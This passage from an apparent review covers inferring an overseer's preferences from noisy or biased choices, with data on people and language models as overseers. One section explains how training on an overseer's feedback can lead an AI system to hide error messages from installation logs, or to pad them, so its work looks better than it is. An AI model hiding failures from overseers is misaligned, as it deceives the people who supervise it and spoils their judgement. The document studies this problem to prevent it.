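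Suppose the thorough report is worth 0.2 hours more to the overseer than the short one. She underestimates that gap by 1 hour nine times in ten and overestimates it by 9 hours one time in ten. Her errors average zero, but she still picks the short report 90% of the time. An assistant that allows for errors of this kind can't infer from her choices which report she prefers.

Assuming that the overseer picks the better option more often than the worse one would rule out these errors. It would also rule out a bias towards long reports, which she has in the earlier example, so this normative assumption is false there.

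### Biases that look like different circumstances

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, however strange. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a simple and quite plausible bias. A user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability that she has to learn. In each round she draws a success rate for every option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw (Thompson sampling). The observer sees which options she picks but not whether they succeed.

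With a *static* bias, the overseer perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to succeed with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). Suppose two writing tools produce good reports 80% and 50% of the time, and the overseer recognizes only half of the good reports as good (u = 0.5, v = 0). She will choose between the tools exactly as an unbiased overseer with the same initial beliefs would if the tools succeeded 40% and 25% of the time.

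That bias leaves the tools in the right order, but other biases do not. If bad reports tend to look more impressive than good ones, with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, the tools seem to succeed 32% and 50% of the time, and she comes to favour the worse one. In both cases the two explanations predict the same choices, however many rounds are observed. Classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained on up to 800 rounds of simulated choices identified the biased users no better than chance.

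The result is different for confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the user always recognises successes, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to perceive its failures as successes. She can get permanently stuck with a bad option. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

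An observer can expose this bias by making the option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon abandons it, but a biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user starts out confident enough, a finite number of forced failures can distinguish the two types with any desired reliability. In simulation, telling them apart well took 16 rounds when the observer could force the user to keep picking the option, and 27 when it could not.

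The same test can fail for the static bias. If v = 0, the biased user and her unbiased counterpart both perceive every forced failure as a failure, so they continue to behave identically. Forcing successes should work better, because only the biased user would miss some of them. An observer therefore has to know roughly what kind of bias to look for before it can choose a useful intervention. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions identify a static bias when v is positive, and whether observation alone can identify confirmation bias.

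They do not recommend the test for real users. Sixteen failures in a row would be infuriating, and they argue that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. An assistant could more reasonably show its overseer real evidence that a favourite tool has failed and see whether she changes her mind.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

Sometimes the overseer's judgement is sound but her information is incomplete. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models an overseer who makes softmax choices based on what she *believes* happened in each case. Her log-odds are λ times the difference in expected value under those beliefs.

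In their main example, an AI system installs software and the overseer reads the log. The system can hide error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a package, she can't tell whether the system skipped it or failed to install it and hid the errors. Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0 to her, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention a package, she values that log at −0.6, far above the −5 for a visible failure. Standard training from her feedback then teaches the system to hide its errors, although a hidden failure is the worst outcome for her.

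Lang and colleagues prove that such training goes wrong in specific ways. Assume that what the overseer sees is fully determined by what happened. A policy that is optimal according to her feedback but not in reality must then do at least one of two things, compared with a truly optimal policy that her feedback does not rate as optimal:

- *Deceptive inflation*: it makes her overestimate its performance more, and looks better to her as a result.
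- *Overjustification*: it makes her underestimate its performance less, but delivers less real value.

A system is overjustifying if, to prove that an installation succeeded, it fills the log with details the overseer doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan next steps.

If the assistant knows the overseer's beliefs, it can interpret her feedback as an evaluation of what she thought had happened. Some ambiguity may remain, even with unlimited answers and a known λ. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppressed error messages, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that it did. The assistant can then learn from her answers only the average, which is 0.9 times the value of an ordinary success plus 0.1 times the value of a success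 with suppression. An average of 5 fits values of 5 and 5, but it also fits 4 and 14, which would make suppressing errors look much better than an ordinary success.

In general, the overseer's answers do not rule out changes to her values that average to zero under every belief she might form. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the overseer's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than the results on misspecified behaviour, but it requires the assistant to know her beliefs quite well.

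*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a belief as a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present, since nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible history of a computer system. In these terms, the overseer who is biased towards long reports believes that a padded page brings 0.7 units of thoroughness along with one page of reading. If the assistant knows this, it can subtract 0.7 from the log-odds of 0.5 to recover the true value of a page, −0.2 hours.

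The subtraction also requires knowing how much the overseer values thoroughness, so she must answer some queries where the thoroughness she believes she sees does not rise with length. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the features of everything the AI system might do are weighted sums of the features the overseer believes she is seeing. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate people's beliefs, but have not tested this.

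### Errors that fade

An overseer who is still learning what she likes makes mistakes that more data can correct. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers two kinds of learner.

The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as this learner by copying her previous action, but can't learn how much she values the alternatives. A learner who has always picked the first option may like it best or may value all the options equally, since she would have no regret in either case.

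The second learner chooses by softmax with a known λ, using estimates of her own utilities that gradually become accurate. The observer can recover all the utilities up to a constant by taking the logarithm of how often she has picked each option and dividing by λ. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1 and λ is 1, but for the first 100 answers she thinks they are equally good. The inferred gap will be about 0.89 after 1,000 answers and 0.99 after 10,000. An assistant that gave less weight to old answers could approach the true gap sooner.

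This works only if her estimates approach the truth. An overseer who never finds out that the extra pages were padding has no reason to correct her estimates, and one with confirmation bias may become more confident in her mistake.

### What survives a wrong noise model

Some inferences do not depend on softmax. Suppose the overseer picks A over B with probability F(U(A) − U(B)), where F is any increasing function that treats the two options symmetrically, so that F(−z) = 1 − F(z). Then F(0) = 1/2, so she picks each option half the time when they are equally valuable to her, and otherwise picks the better one more than half the time. This holds even if F differs from query to query.

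The assistant can use this to measure her preferences in units of time without knowing λ. It adds a time saving to B and increases the saving until she picks A and B equally often. If that takes a saving of 100 minutes, A is worth 100 minutes more to her than B. The indifference point is the same whatever λ is, so the assistant no longer risks misjudging the gap by applying a λ measured on simpler queries.

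λ still determines how many answers this takes. With 100 answers near the indifference point, the standard error is about 4 minutes if λ is 3 per hour and 20 minutes if it is 0.6.

Different errors affect the indifference point differently:

| Error | Effect on the indifference point |
|---|---|
| Clicks at random 10% of the time | None |
| Favours whichever option comes first | None, if each option comes first half the time |
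| Notices only half of any time saving | Twice the true gap |
| Credits each padded page with 0.7 units of thoroughness | Shifts by 42 minutes per page |

The last two errors violate the symmetry assumption because the overseer no longer splits her choices evenly between equally valuable options. If we find her indifference point, we don't need to know how noisy she is, but we still need to know whether she is biased.

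Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, apply a related idea to decisions people make anyway. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever the probability of a heart attack exceeds a threshold c. If we scale the losses to add up to 1, the loss from treating a healthy patient is c and the loss from failing to treat a sick one is 1 − c. The threshold therefore reveals how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

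Suppose the assistant attaches to each report the probability that it contains a serious error, and the overseer checks the report when that probability is above 20%. Missing an error must then be four times as bad for her as an unnecessary check. We can infer only this ratio from the threshold, but if a check takes 15 minutes, missing an error is as bad for her as losing an hour. If her decisions are noisy, the threshold becomes the probability at which she checks half the time, and the argument about symmetric noise applies.

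Clear cases are useless for this purpose. If every report were certainly right or certainly wrong, she would make the same decisions whether missing an error set her back an hour or a week. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for a decision maker who never errs, the number of decisions needed is inversely proportional to the allowed estimation error and to how common cases near the threshold are. Halving the estimation error takes only twice as many decisions, compared with about four times as many when the choices are noisy.

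They also show that some systematic errors are manageable. Suppose the overseer ignores the reports' citations but otherwise decides as well as she can. If the assistant knows this, it can calculate the probability of an error from the remaining information and find her threshold on that scale. Under further conditions, the assistant can recover her threshold even without knowing in advance which information she ignores.

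But the assistant must know how likely an error is given what the overseer sees, and her own estimate must match that probability. If she believes the probability is 40% when it is really 20%, the assistant will use 20% and infer that she loses 60 minutes to a missed error, when she loses only 22.5.

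## How well softmax fits human choices

An assistant that fits softmax to its overseer's answers assumes that she chooses more reliably when the options differ more in value. It also assumes that her log-odds of choosing the better option grow in proportion to the difference, which gives a logistic curve, and that the same λ holds across tasks and over time, and often across people. Evidence from human choices supports the first assumption fairly well. The logistic curve does worse in careful tests, and λ seems to vary a good deal.

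### Estimates from laboratory games

Many estimates of λ come from games played for money, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and can treat them as the players' utilities. Wu and colleagues took their value of 7.6 from two studies, published in 2010 and 2011, of people playing Stackelberg games. Their range of 4 to 16 comes from three papers on simpler matrix games, the oldest from 1960. All of these estimates are for utilities scaled from 0 to 1. If two options differ by 0.1 on that scale, a player picks the better one 60% of the time when λ is 4, 68% when it is 7.6 and 83% when it is 16.

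These estimates of λ can be interpreted only with the scale of the payoffs. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, estimated a λ of 7.5 in a game whose payoffs ran from €8 to €48. Setting €8 to 0 and €48 to 1 makes one unit of utility worth €40, so λ is about 0.19 per euro, and a player choosing between two options that differ by one euro picks the better one 55% of the time. If the payoffs had spanned only €4, a λ of 7.5 would be about 1.9 per euro, and the player would pick the better option 87% of the time.

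An assistant that used 7.6 for its overseer would therefore have to decide which outcomes count as 0 and 1. If 0 is a useless report and 1 is a perfect one, two decent drafts might differ by 0.05, and the model predicts that she would pick the better one 59% of the time. If 0 and 1 are the worst and best drafts currently available, it predicts that she would pick the best over the worst 99.95% of the time. The laboratory estimates do not determine which scale to use.

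### A test without the logistic curve

Haile and colleagues showed that quantal response with unrestricted errors can fit any behaviour in a single game. This no longer holds across many games if each person's utility for money and distribution of errors stay the same. Hoelzemann and colleagues used this restriction to test quantal response without assuming that errors are logistic or that utility is proportional to money.

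In one experiment, 100 students at the University of Vienna played 200 rounds of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Losing paid €8. Winning paid €16 with one of a player's two actions and between €10 and €48 with the other, and the prizes changed from round to round. In Nash equilibrium, a player's choice probabilities depend only on the other player's prize. But the students also chose an action more often when their own prize for it went up, as quantal response predicts.

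The researchers tested the fit by checking whether choices in rounds with middling prizes, about half of the total, departed from the model that fitted the other rounds. They did this for all the students together and then for each student separately. If the model were exactly right, the whole group's test statistic would exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time.

| Utility for money | Errors | Test statistic, whole group | Students for whom the test rejected the model |
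|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logistic | 246 | 70% |
| Any increasing function | Logistic | 182 | About 50% |
| Linear | Any distribution | 95 | About 50% |
| Any increasing function | Any distribution | 94 | 30% |

The test rejected quantal response for the whole group under all four sets of assumptions, but a test on 20,000 choices will reject a model for quite small misfits. With unrestricted errors, the model captured over 90% of the possible improvement on random guessing. Some of the rejections of individual players are also probably false alarms. In simulations with 200 choices per player, the most flexible test rejected 8% to 13% of players who followed quantal response, instead of the intended 5%.

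The evidence supports the logistic curve less well than it supports the general idea of quantal response. Compared with a logistic distribution of the same variance, the estimated errors were more often small, more often very large and less often moderate. An assistant that assumed logistic errors would infer from the occasional very large mistake that the options were closer in value than they were.

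Part of this pattern could come from pooling people with different values of λ, as Russell Golman pointed out in 2011. Suppose half of a group has λ = 1 and the other half has λ = 5. When two options differ by 1, the group picks the better one 86% of the time, so the log-odds are 1.8. When they differ by 3, the group picks it 98% of the time, and the log-odds are 3.7. Tripling the difference only doubles the log-odds, even though every member follows softmax exactly. But pooling can't explain all of it, because the test also rejected logistic errors for about half of the individual students, even when utility could take any increasing form.

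The students also favoured whichever action was at the top of the screen, as if it were worth about €3 more than it was. At λ = 7.5, this bias turns an even choice into a 65–35 split. A model that assumes errors average zero would not capture it.

These results come from one type of game, and players in a game can err in ways that an overseer can't. For example, a student may have misjudged what the opponent would do, and the test cannot distinguish that from a failure of quantal response. Other games give mixed results. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a 2019 study of games with three actions per player that also rejected quantal response for the whole group, but could not reject it for more than half of the individuals.

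### Recovering a known preference

A model that predicts choices well may still misjudge what people want. In *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Chui (2023) tested several models by how accurately they recovered a known value.

In the main experiment, 185 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk played 24 games with three actions each and payoffs between 0 and 100. They saw only the payoffs. Afterwards, Chui split each payoff into units of an imaginary good plus a payment. If the hidden value of a unit was 20, for instance, a payoff of 70 might become 2 units and a payment of 30. Chui then tried to recover the hidden value from the units, the payments and the players' choices, using 25 random splits for each of five hidden values.

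The payments enter utility on a known scale, as does a time saving added to one of two reports. When Chui left out the payments, the otherwise most accurate model estimated a value of 54 for a good whose true value was 5.

Besides Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium, Chui tested two other descriptions of the players:

- *Cognitive hierarchy* has players reason a limited number of steps ahead, responding by softmax to those who reason fewer steps.
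- *Rules of thumb* describe players who ignore what others will do and look for the highest possible payoff, the best worst case, the fairest outcome or the largest joint payoff. They follow each rule by softmax too, and sometimes choose at random.

| Model | Average error, true value 5 | True value 20 | True value 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| Quantal response | 14% | 11% | 10% |
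| Quantal response, with some players choosing at random | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Rules of thumb only | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| Quantal response and rules of thumb | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Cognitive hierarchy and rules of thumb | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Allowing for softmax errors made a very large difference when the good was worth little. Describing the remaining errors better then roughly halved the inaccuracy. Treating some players as purely random did much worse than plain softmax at low values, perhaps because choices that are hard to explain can then count as noise and everyone else as nearly perfect.

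Chui ran three other versions of the experiment, and in one of them, with 181 people, no model was significantly better than the others. Plain quantal response had an average error between 18% and 30% in that version. Participants also never saw the imaginary good, so the experiment does not show that people weigh real goods against money this neatly.

Chui's estimates of λ were much less stable than the estimates of value. In one model that combined softmax players with other types, the fitted λ ranged from 0.02 to 0.24 per point depending on the hidden value, although the choices were the same each time. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this range is about 2 to 24, wider than the one Wu and colleagues collected from different experiments. The average estimates of value were still within 3% of the truth. If its queries include something of known value, an assistant may therefore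 learn its overseer's trade-offs quite accurately while remaining unsure of λ.

### One person, several ways of choosing

A single λ also assumes that a person chooses in the same way each time. Kline (2018), in *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games*, relaxed this assumption using data from an experiment on two-player guessing games. The alternative account is that people switch between decision rules. Under some of these rules, a player eliminates guesses that could not be the best response to anything the other player did, then repeats this with the remaining guesses.

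The most common type of player, about 44% of the total, ruled out nothing 49% of the time and went through one round of elimination 31% of the time. The rest of the time, they used other rules, including Nash equilibrium. Kline points out that an experimenter can't tell from a single game whether everyone mixes two rules or each person always uses just one. The experimenter has to watch the same people play several games.

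An overseer could switch in a similar way. Suppose she reads carefully half the time, always picking the better report, and clicks at random the other half. She then picks the better report 75% of the time, however much the two differ in value. An assistant that fits softmax to easy and hard comparisons separately would conclude that λ falls as the difference grows, even though her behavior varies only in whether she reads the reports.

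### What people value when they judge behaviour

People often train AI systems by choosing between two short clips of behaviour. To test whether these choices follow a logistic curve, we need to know which quantity to put into it. Most research assumed that people judge a clip by its summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge it by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

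One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it ends before the crash, but the second has less regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

Knox and colleagues taught people on Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and moves, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences between pairs of clips from 50 participants. They measured fit by cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the recorded answers.

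| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds on every pair | 0.69 | 50% |
| Softmax on summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Softmax on regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people's choices better, but neither model predicted them very well. Some of the remaining loss was unavoidable because people could answer that they had no preference, and the loss on those answers can't go below 0.69. Both models used the logistic curve with a scale fitted to the data, so the comparison is evidence about what people value in a clip, not about the shape of the curve.

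The difference affects what an assistant would learn. If a driver's reward for each move changes from −1 to +1, the best behaviour changes from reaching the destination quickly to never arriving. When two clips contain the same number of moves, this change raises their summed rewards equally, so preferences based on summed reward stay the same, but preferences based on regret would change. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from the human answers, both models led to near-optimal driving given enough data, and the regret model did so more often with small datasets. They had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which makes the result for regret more convincing.

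A follow-up suggests that the quantity guiding people's choices can change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed some participants the summed reward of each clip and others its regret, without telling them to use it. A control group of 42 people saw neither. In both groups that saw a score, answers moved significantly towards the displayed quantity. This also held when the researchers dropped the logistic curve and counted how often people picked the clip with the better score.

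Training people to judge by either summed reward or regret also worked, at least in the task where they had practised. In a new task with a spaceship, those trained on summed reward still followed it more closely than the control group did. Those trained on regret showed no such effect, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this was because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

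A λ fitted with one display or question may not carry over to another, just as a λ fitted to comparisons may not carry over to demonstrations. When people compare single replies from a language model, summed reward and regret differ little, because nothing follows the reply within the task.

### Whether people repeat their answers

Asking the same question twice directly measures noise. In a study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses to their own past queries, one that drew on stored memories about them and one that did not. Ten participants returned after three days and answered 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

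If a person choosing between two responses independently picks her favoured one with probability p each time, she makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives the last two columns below.

| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Implied p | Implied log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71% | 0.9 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85% | 1.7 |
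| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 80% | 1.4 |

People repeated their answers more often when they had expressed a stronger preference, as softmax predicts. But the gap between the two groups is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, and all the answers come from ten people, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The calculation also treats all comparisons within a group as equally difficult. A repeat answer of "about the same" would count as a change, which could make people look noisier than they are.

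Even a much larger retest would not separate λ from the utility difference. People might repeat "much better" answers more often because the options differ more in value, or because a striking difference makes them pay more attention.

Because the "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent, the researchers trained and tested a reward model on only the "much better" ones. This makes sense for predicting clear preferences, and the model predicted 72.8% of them correctly. (If p is 85%, a model that always picked the favoured response would be right 85% of the time.) But an assistant learning the relative sizes of its overseer's preferences should keep the weak ones too.

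People can agree almost perfectly on other tasks. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that when nine people rated 300 responses from language models, the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. This doesn't measure whether each person would repeat their own ratings. It also doesn't show that their λ was high, because even fairly careless people will agree if some responses are excellent and others are terrible.

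### When inconsistency is not noise

When an overseer chooses between two options, a low but positive λ makes her less consistent but doesn't change which option she picks more often. So if everyone in a group has the same preferences, removing the least consistent people should make the majority clearer but should not reverse it, except by chance.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistency systematically pushed ratings in particular directions. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

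The average rating can shift even when no annotator favours either side. Random ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50, so if careful annotators rate a prompt 20, careless ones will pull the average up. The majority view in a small group can also change by chance. Still, an assistant that gave every annotator the same λ would reach different conclusions about harm depending on which annotators it included.

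Ghafouri and colleagues accept that softmax-like models are often reasonable. If somebody picks A over B in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind each time, she has a weak preference for A, and it makes sense to train on it. They object to treating answers the same way when the person has no preference and answers only because the task demands it, or when her answers depend on the wording or order of the options. Political scientists found people answering without a preference in the 1960s, when many people who answered the same policy questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect such problems to be worse for contested questions of value than for comparisons where one response is clearly better.

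One recommendation is to repeat questions, reword them and vary the order of the options to find out which kind of inconsistency is present. But these checks don't detect when people consistently interpret the same question in different ways. Asked which response is more "helpful", one person may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Each could answer consistently, so an assistant would estimate a high λ for all three.

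## How well softmax fits the choices of AI overseers

The overseer may itself be a language model. Such a model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token it could write next. The software that runs it then draws one token with probability proportional to exp(logit/τ), where τ is the *sampling temperature*. If the overseer must answer with a single letter, its log-odds of answering A over B are

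(logit(A) − logit(B)) / τ.

This is exactly the softmax rule, with logits in place of utilities. Whoever runs the model can usually set the temperature τ and, with some models, read the logits directly, neither of which is possible with a person.

Some set of utilities fits any chooser who gives every option some chance of being picked, so the exact match is weak evidence about the overseer's objective. The logits represent what the overseer wants only if they equal κU plus a constant, where U stays the same when the question changes in ways that should not matter. Under this assumption, λ = κ/τ. Buchanan and Foster (2026) state the assumption explicitly and test parts of it in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*.

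When an AI overseer answers with a single letter and its logits are readable, one forward pass gives its exact log-odds, so they don't have to be estimated from a small number of answers.

Neither the logits nor the temperature reveals the scale of utility, though. Suppose the logits for two drafts differ by 1. The overseer picks the better draft 73% of the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5 and 62% at τ = 2. A one-hour gap with κ = 1 per hour predicts all three rates, and so does a six-minute gap with κ = 10 per hour. Halving the temperature doubles λ, but the assistant still doesn't know the value of λ. Buchanan and Foster likewise note that varying the temperature adds nothing to identification.

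### Where the randomness comes from

Changing the temperature is still a useful test. If all the randomness comes from drawing the final letter, halving τ doubles the log-odds on every query.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so randomness enters at many points. Suppose the overseer's reasoning has two independent branch points, each equally likely to favour A or B, and it answers B only if both favour B. It then answers A 75% of the time at every temperature. Now suppose it answers A only if both branch points favour A, each with log-odds of 2 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature to 0.5 raises the rate of A from 78% to 96%, which multiplies the log-odds of A by 2.7, whereas a softmax over the two answers would double them.

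Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, on a task with a known correct answer. The prompt described two boxes of red and blue balls, gave the probability that each box was chosen, and stated the colour of a ball drawn from the chosen box. The model reasoned in writing and then named a box. The researchers used 400 scenarios, repeating each 20 times at three temperatures. They set utility to 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

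| Temperature | Estimated λ | How often it names a box that is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 100% |
| 0.5 | 13.25 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 8.93 | 97% |

The last column is derived from the fitted curve. With utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, λ is about 18 at temperature 1. This is slightly above the range of 4 to 16 from experiments on people, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

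Halving the temperature multiplied λ by about 1.5. If the only randomness had been in the final letter, λ would have doubled. The standard errors are 39% and 30% of the two estimates, so the data are consistent with a doubling and even with no change.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) varied the temperature for Claude Haiku 4.5 in a bluffing game. The model bluffed 57%, 65%, 50% and 55% of the time at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, with standard errors of about 5 percentage points. They call the test underpowered, since it had only ten games at each temperature. A bluffing rate near 50% also makes a poor test of temperature's effect, because log-odds near zero stay near zero at any temperature. A query that the model answers one way 73% of the time would be a better test.

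### Do the logits follow a stable utility?

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return. The models answered with one letter and no written reasoning, at temperature 1. The researchers read the logits of seven models with public weights and estimated log-odds for the other five mostly from repeated answers. They assumed that

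U = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return in percentage points, R is the average squared return, and β measures aversion to risk. One unit of utility is therefore one point of expected return with R held constant.

For the seven models with readable logits, this formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps, which is good evidence that λ is roughly constant within one narrow task. All twelve models always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk. When a model preferred investment X to Y and Y to Z, it also preferred X to Z at least 95% of the time, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which did so 86% of the time.

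The models did worse when the researchers added a third investment inferior to both of the others. Under softmax, adding an option should leave the log-odds between the original two unchanged, and Pitis suggested testing whether it does. The table gives rough conversions of Buchanan and Foster's average scores for six of the models.

| Model | Log-odds per point of return (κ) | Shift in log-odds from adding a worse option | The same shift in points of return |
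|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.63 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.28 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

A shift of 2.7 in log-odds turns an even choice into one that the model makes 94% of the time. By Buchanan and Foster's score, Gemma 4 is the least stable of the twelve models and Llama 3.1 (8B) is the most stable. But their score depends on the shift in log-odds, which is larger for any model with a high κ. Llama's preferences move more than twice as far as Gemma's when the shift is measured in points of return. Llama looks stable mainly because its log-odds change little in response to anything, including the investments themselves.

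The order of the options matters too. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical investments, GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several other models each chose the same label more than 99% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest to an even split, at 58%. The researchers consider this harmless because both labels lead to the same investment. It matters more for an assistant learning an overseer's preferences, because the most informative queries are those where the options are nearly equal.

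The researchers correct for the order of the options by asking each question in both orders and averaging the log-odds in favour of the same option. Averaging the choice rates doesn't work as well. Suppose an overseer favours draft A by log-odds of 1 and whichever draft comes first by 4. It picks A 99% of the time when A comes first and 5% when A comes second. The average rate is 52%, which implies log-odds of only 0.08. Averaging the log-odds, 5 and −3, gives the correct value of 1.

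Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices matched the targets closely. They turned utility differences into target log-odds, which requires choosing a λ as well as a utility function. An overseer trained this way could be a good test for methods of inferring objectives, because the researchers would already know the utility function it was trained on.

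### λ in games, and a parser's default

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper corrects its first version. The corrected version covers 1,855 games that seven models played at temperature 1 in February 2026. In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least as high, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects for 15 rounds without knowing when the game will end.

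| Model | λ in the bluffing game (95% interval) | λ in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.11 (0.93–1.31) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 (0.70–0.86) | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 (0.47–0.58) | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | Withdrawn | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

The zeros do not mean that the models chose at random. GPT-4o mini, for example, cooperated 99.5% of the time. The researchers' utility formula often favours defection, and they searched only for values of λ from 0 to 5. If a model keeps choosing the option with lower utility under the formula, the best fit in that range is 0, though a negative λ would presumably fit better. An assistant that treated these estimates as measures of reliability would ignore six very consistent models because it was wrong about what they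 valued.

The withdrawn estimates have a simpler cause. The researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 mini often used all of these tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The parser, the program that extracts a move from each response, then filled in a default move without reporting a problem. In the bluffing game, these default moves made up 99.5% of Kimi K2 Thinking's moves and 86% of GPT-5 mini's.

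In the prisoner's dilemma, 78% of Kimi K2's responses were empty, and the default for an empty response was to defect. The first version of the paper reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in this game and attributed "strategic defection timing" to it. In an auction game, the default was the theoretically optimal bid, so a model that gave no answer looked perfectly calibrated.

Missing answers could mislead an assistant in the same way. If an AI overseer is indifferent between two drafts but 30% of its answers come back empty and the software records them as A, it will appear to choose A 65% of the time. Checking the raw responses would catch this, but fitting a better choice model would not.

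Even the valid estimates from the bluffing game are hard to interpret. The formula behind them assumes that players are rewarded for the number they claim, but the actual game did not reward this. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore describe λ as a summary of the fit, not a measure of rationality. They also used games left out of the fitting to test how well different models predicted whether a player with a low number would bluff. A single bluff rate for each player predicted this at least as well as softmax. For GPT-4o mini, which has the highest λ in the table, the fixed rate typically gave the actual choice a probability of 70%, while softmax gave it 50%, no better than a coin flip. This counts against softmax combined with that formula, but softmax with the correct payoffs might do better.

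Rewording the rules also changed how often GPT-4o mini bluffed, from 8% of the time under the original instructions to 67% under a formal description and 65% under a minimal one. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% or 59% of the time under all three. Only the original instructions used the word "bluff", and the versions also displayed the permitted claims differently, so the cause is unclear. But an assistant that inferred GPT-4o mini's objective from its choices under the original instructions would badly mispredict its choices under the other two.

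### Are models more consistent than people?

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models, dating from mid-2024 to April 2025, with 360 people on three psychological tasks (120 people per task). In the Iowa task, players learn which of four decks of cards pays best. In the Cambridge task, they guess which colour of box hides a coin and choose how much to bet. In the Wisconsin task, they match cards by a rule that changes without warning.

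For each task, Li and colleagues fitted a choice model with a consistency parameter. In the first two tasks this parameter sets λ in a softmax rule, and in the third it plays a similar role. The table shows the medians, which are comparable only within a column.

| Chooser | Iowa | Cambridge | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 12.5 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 5.5 | 0.45 |
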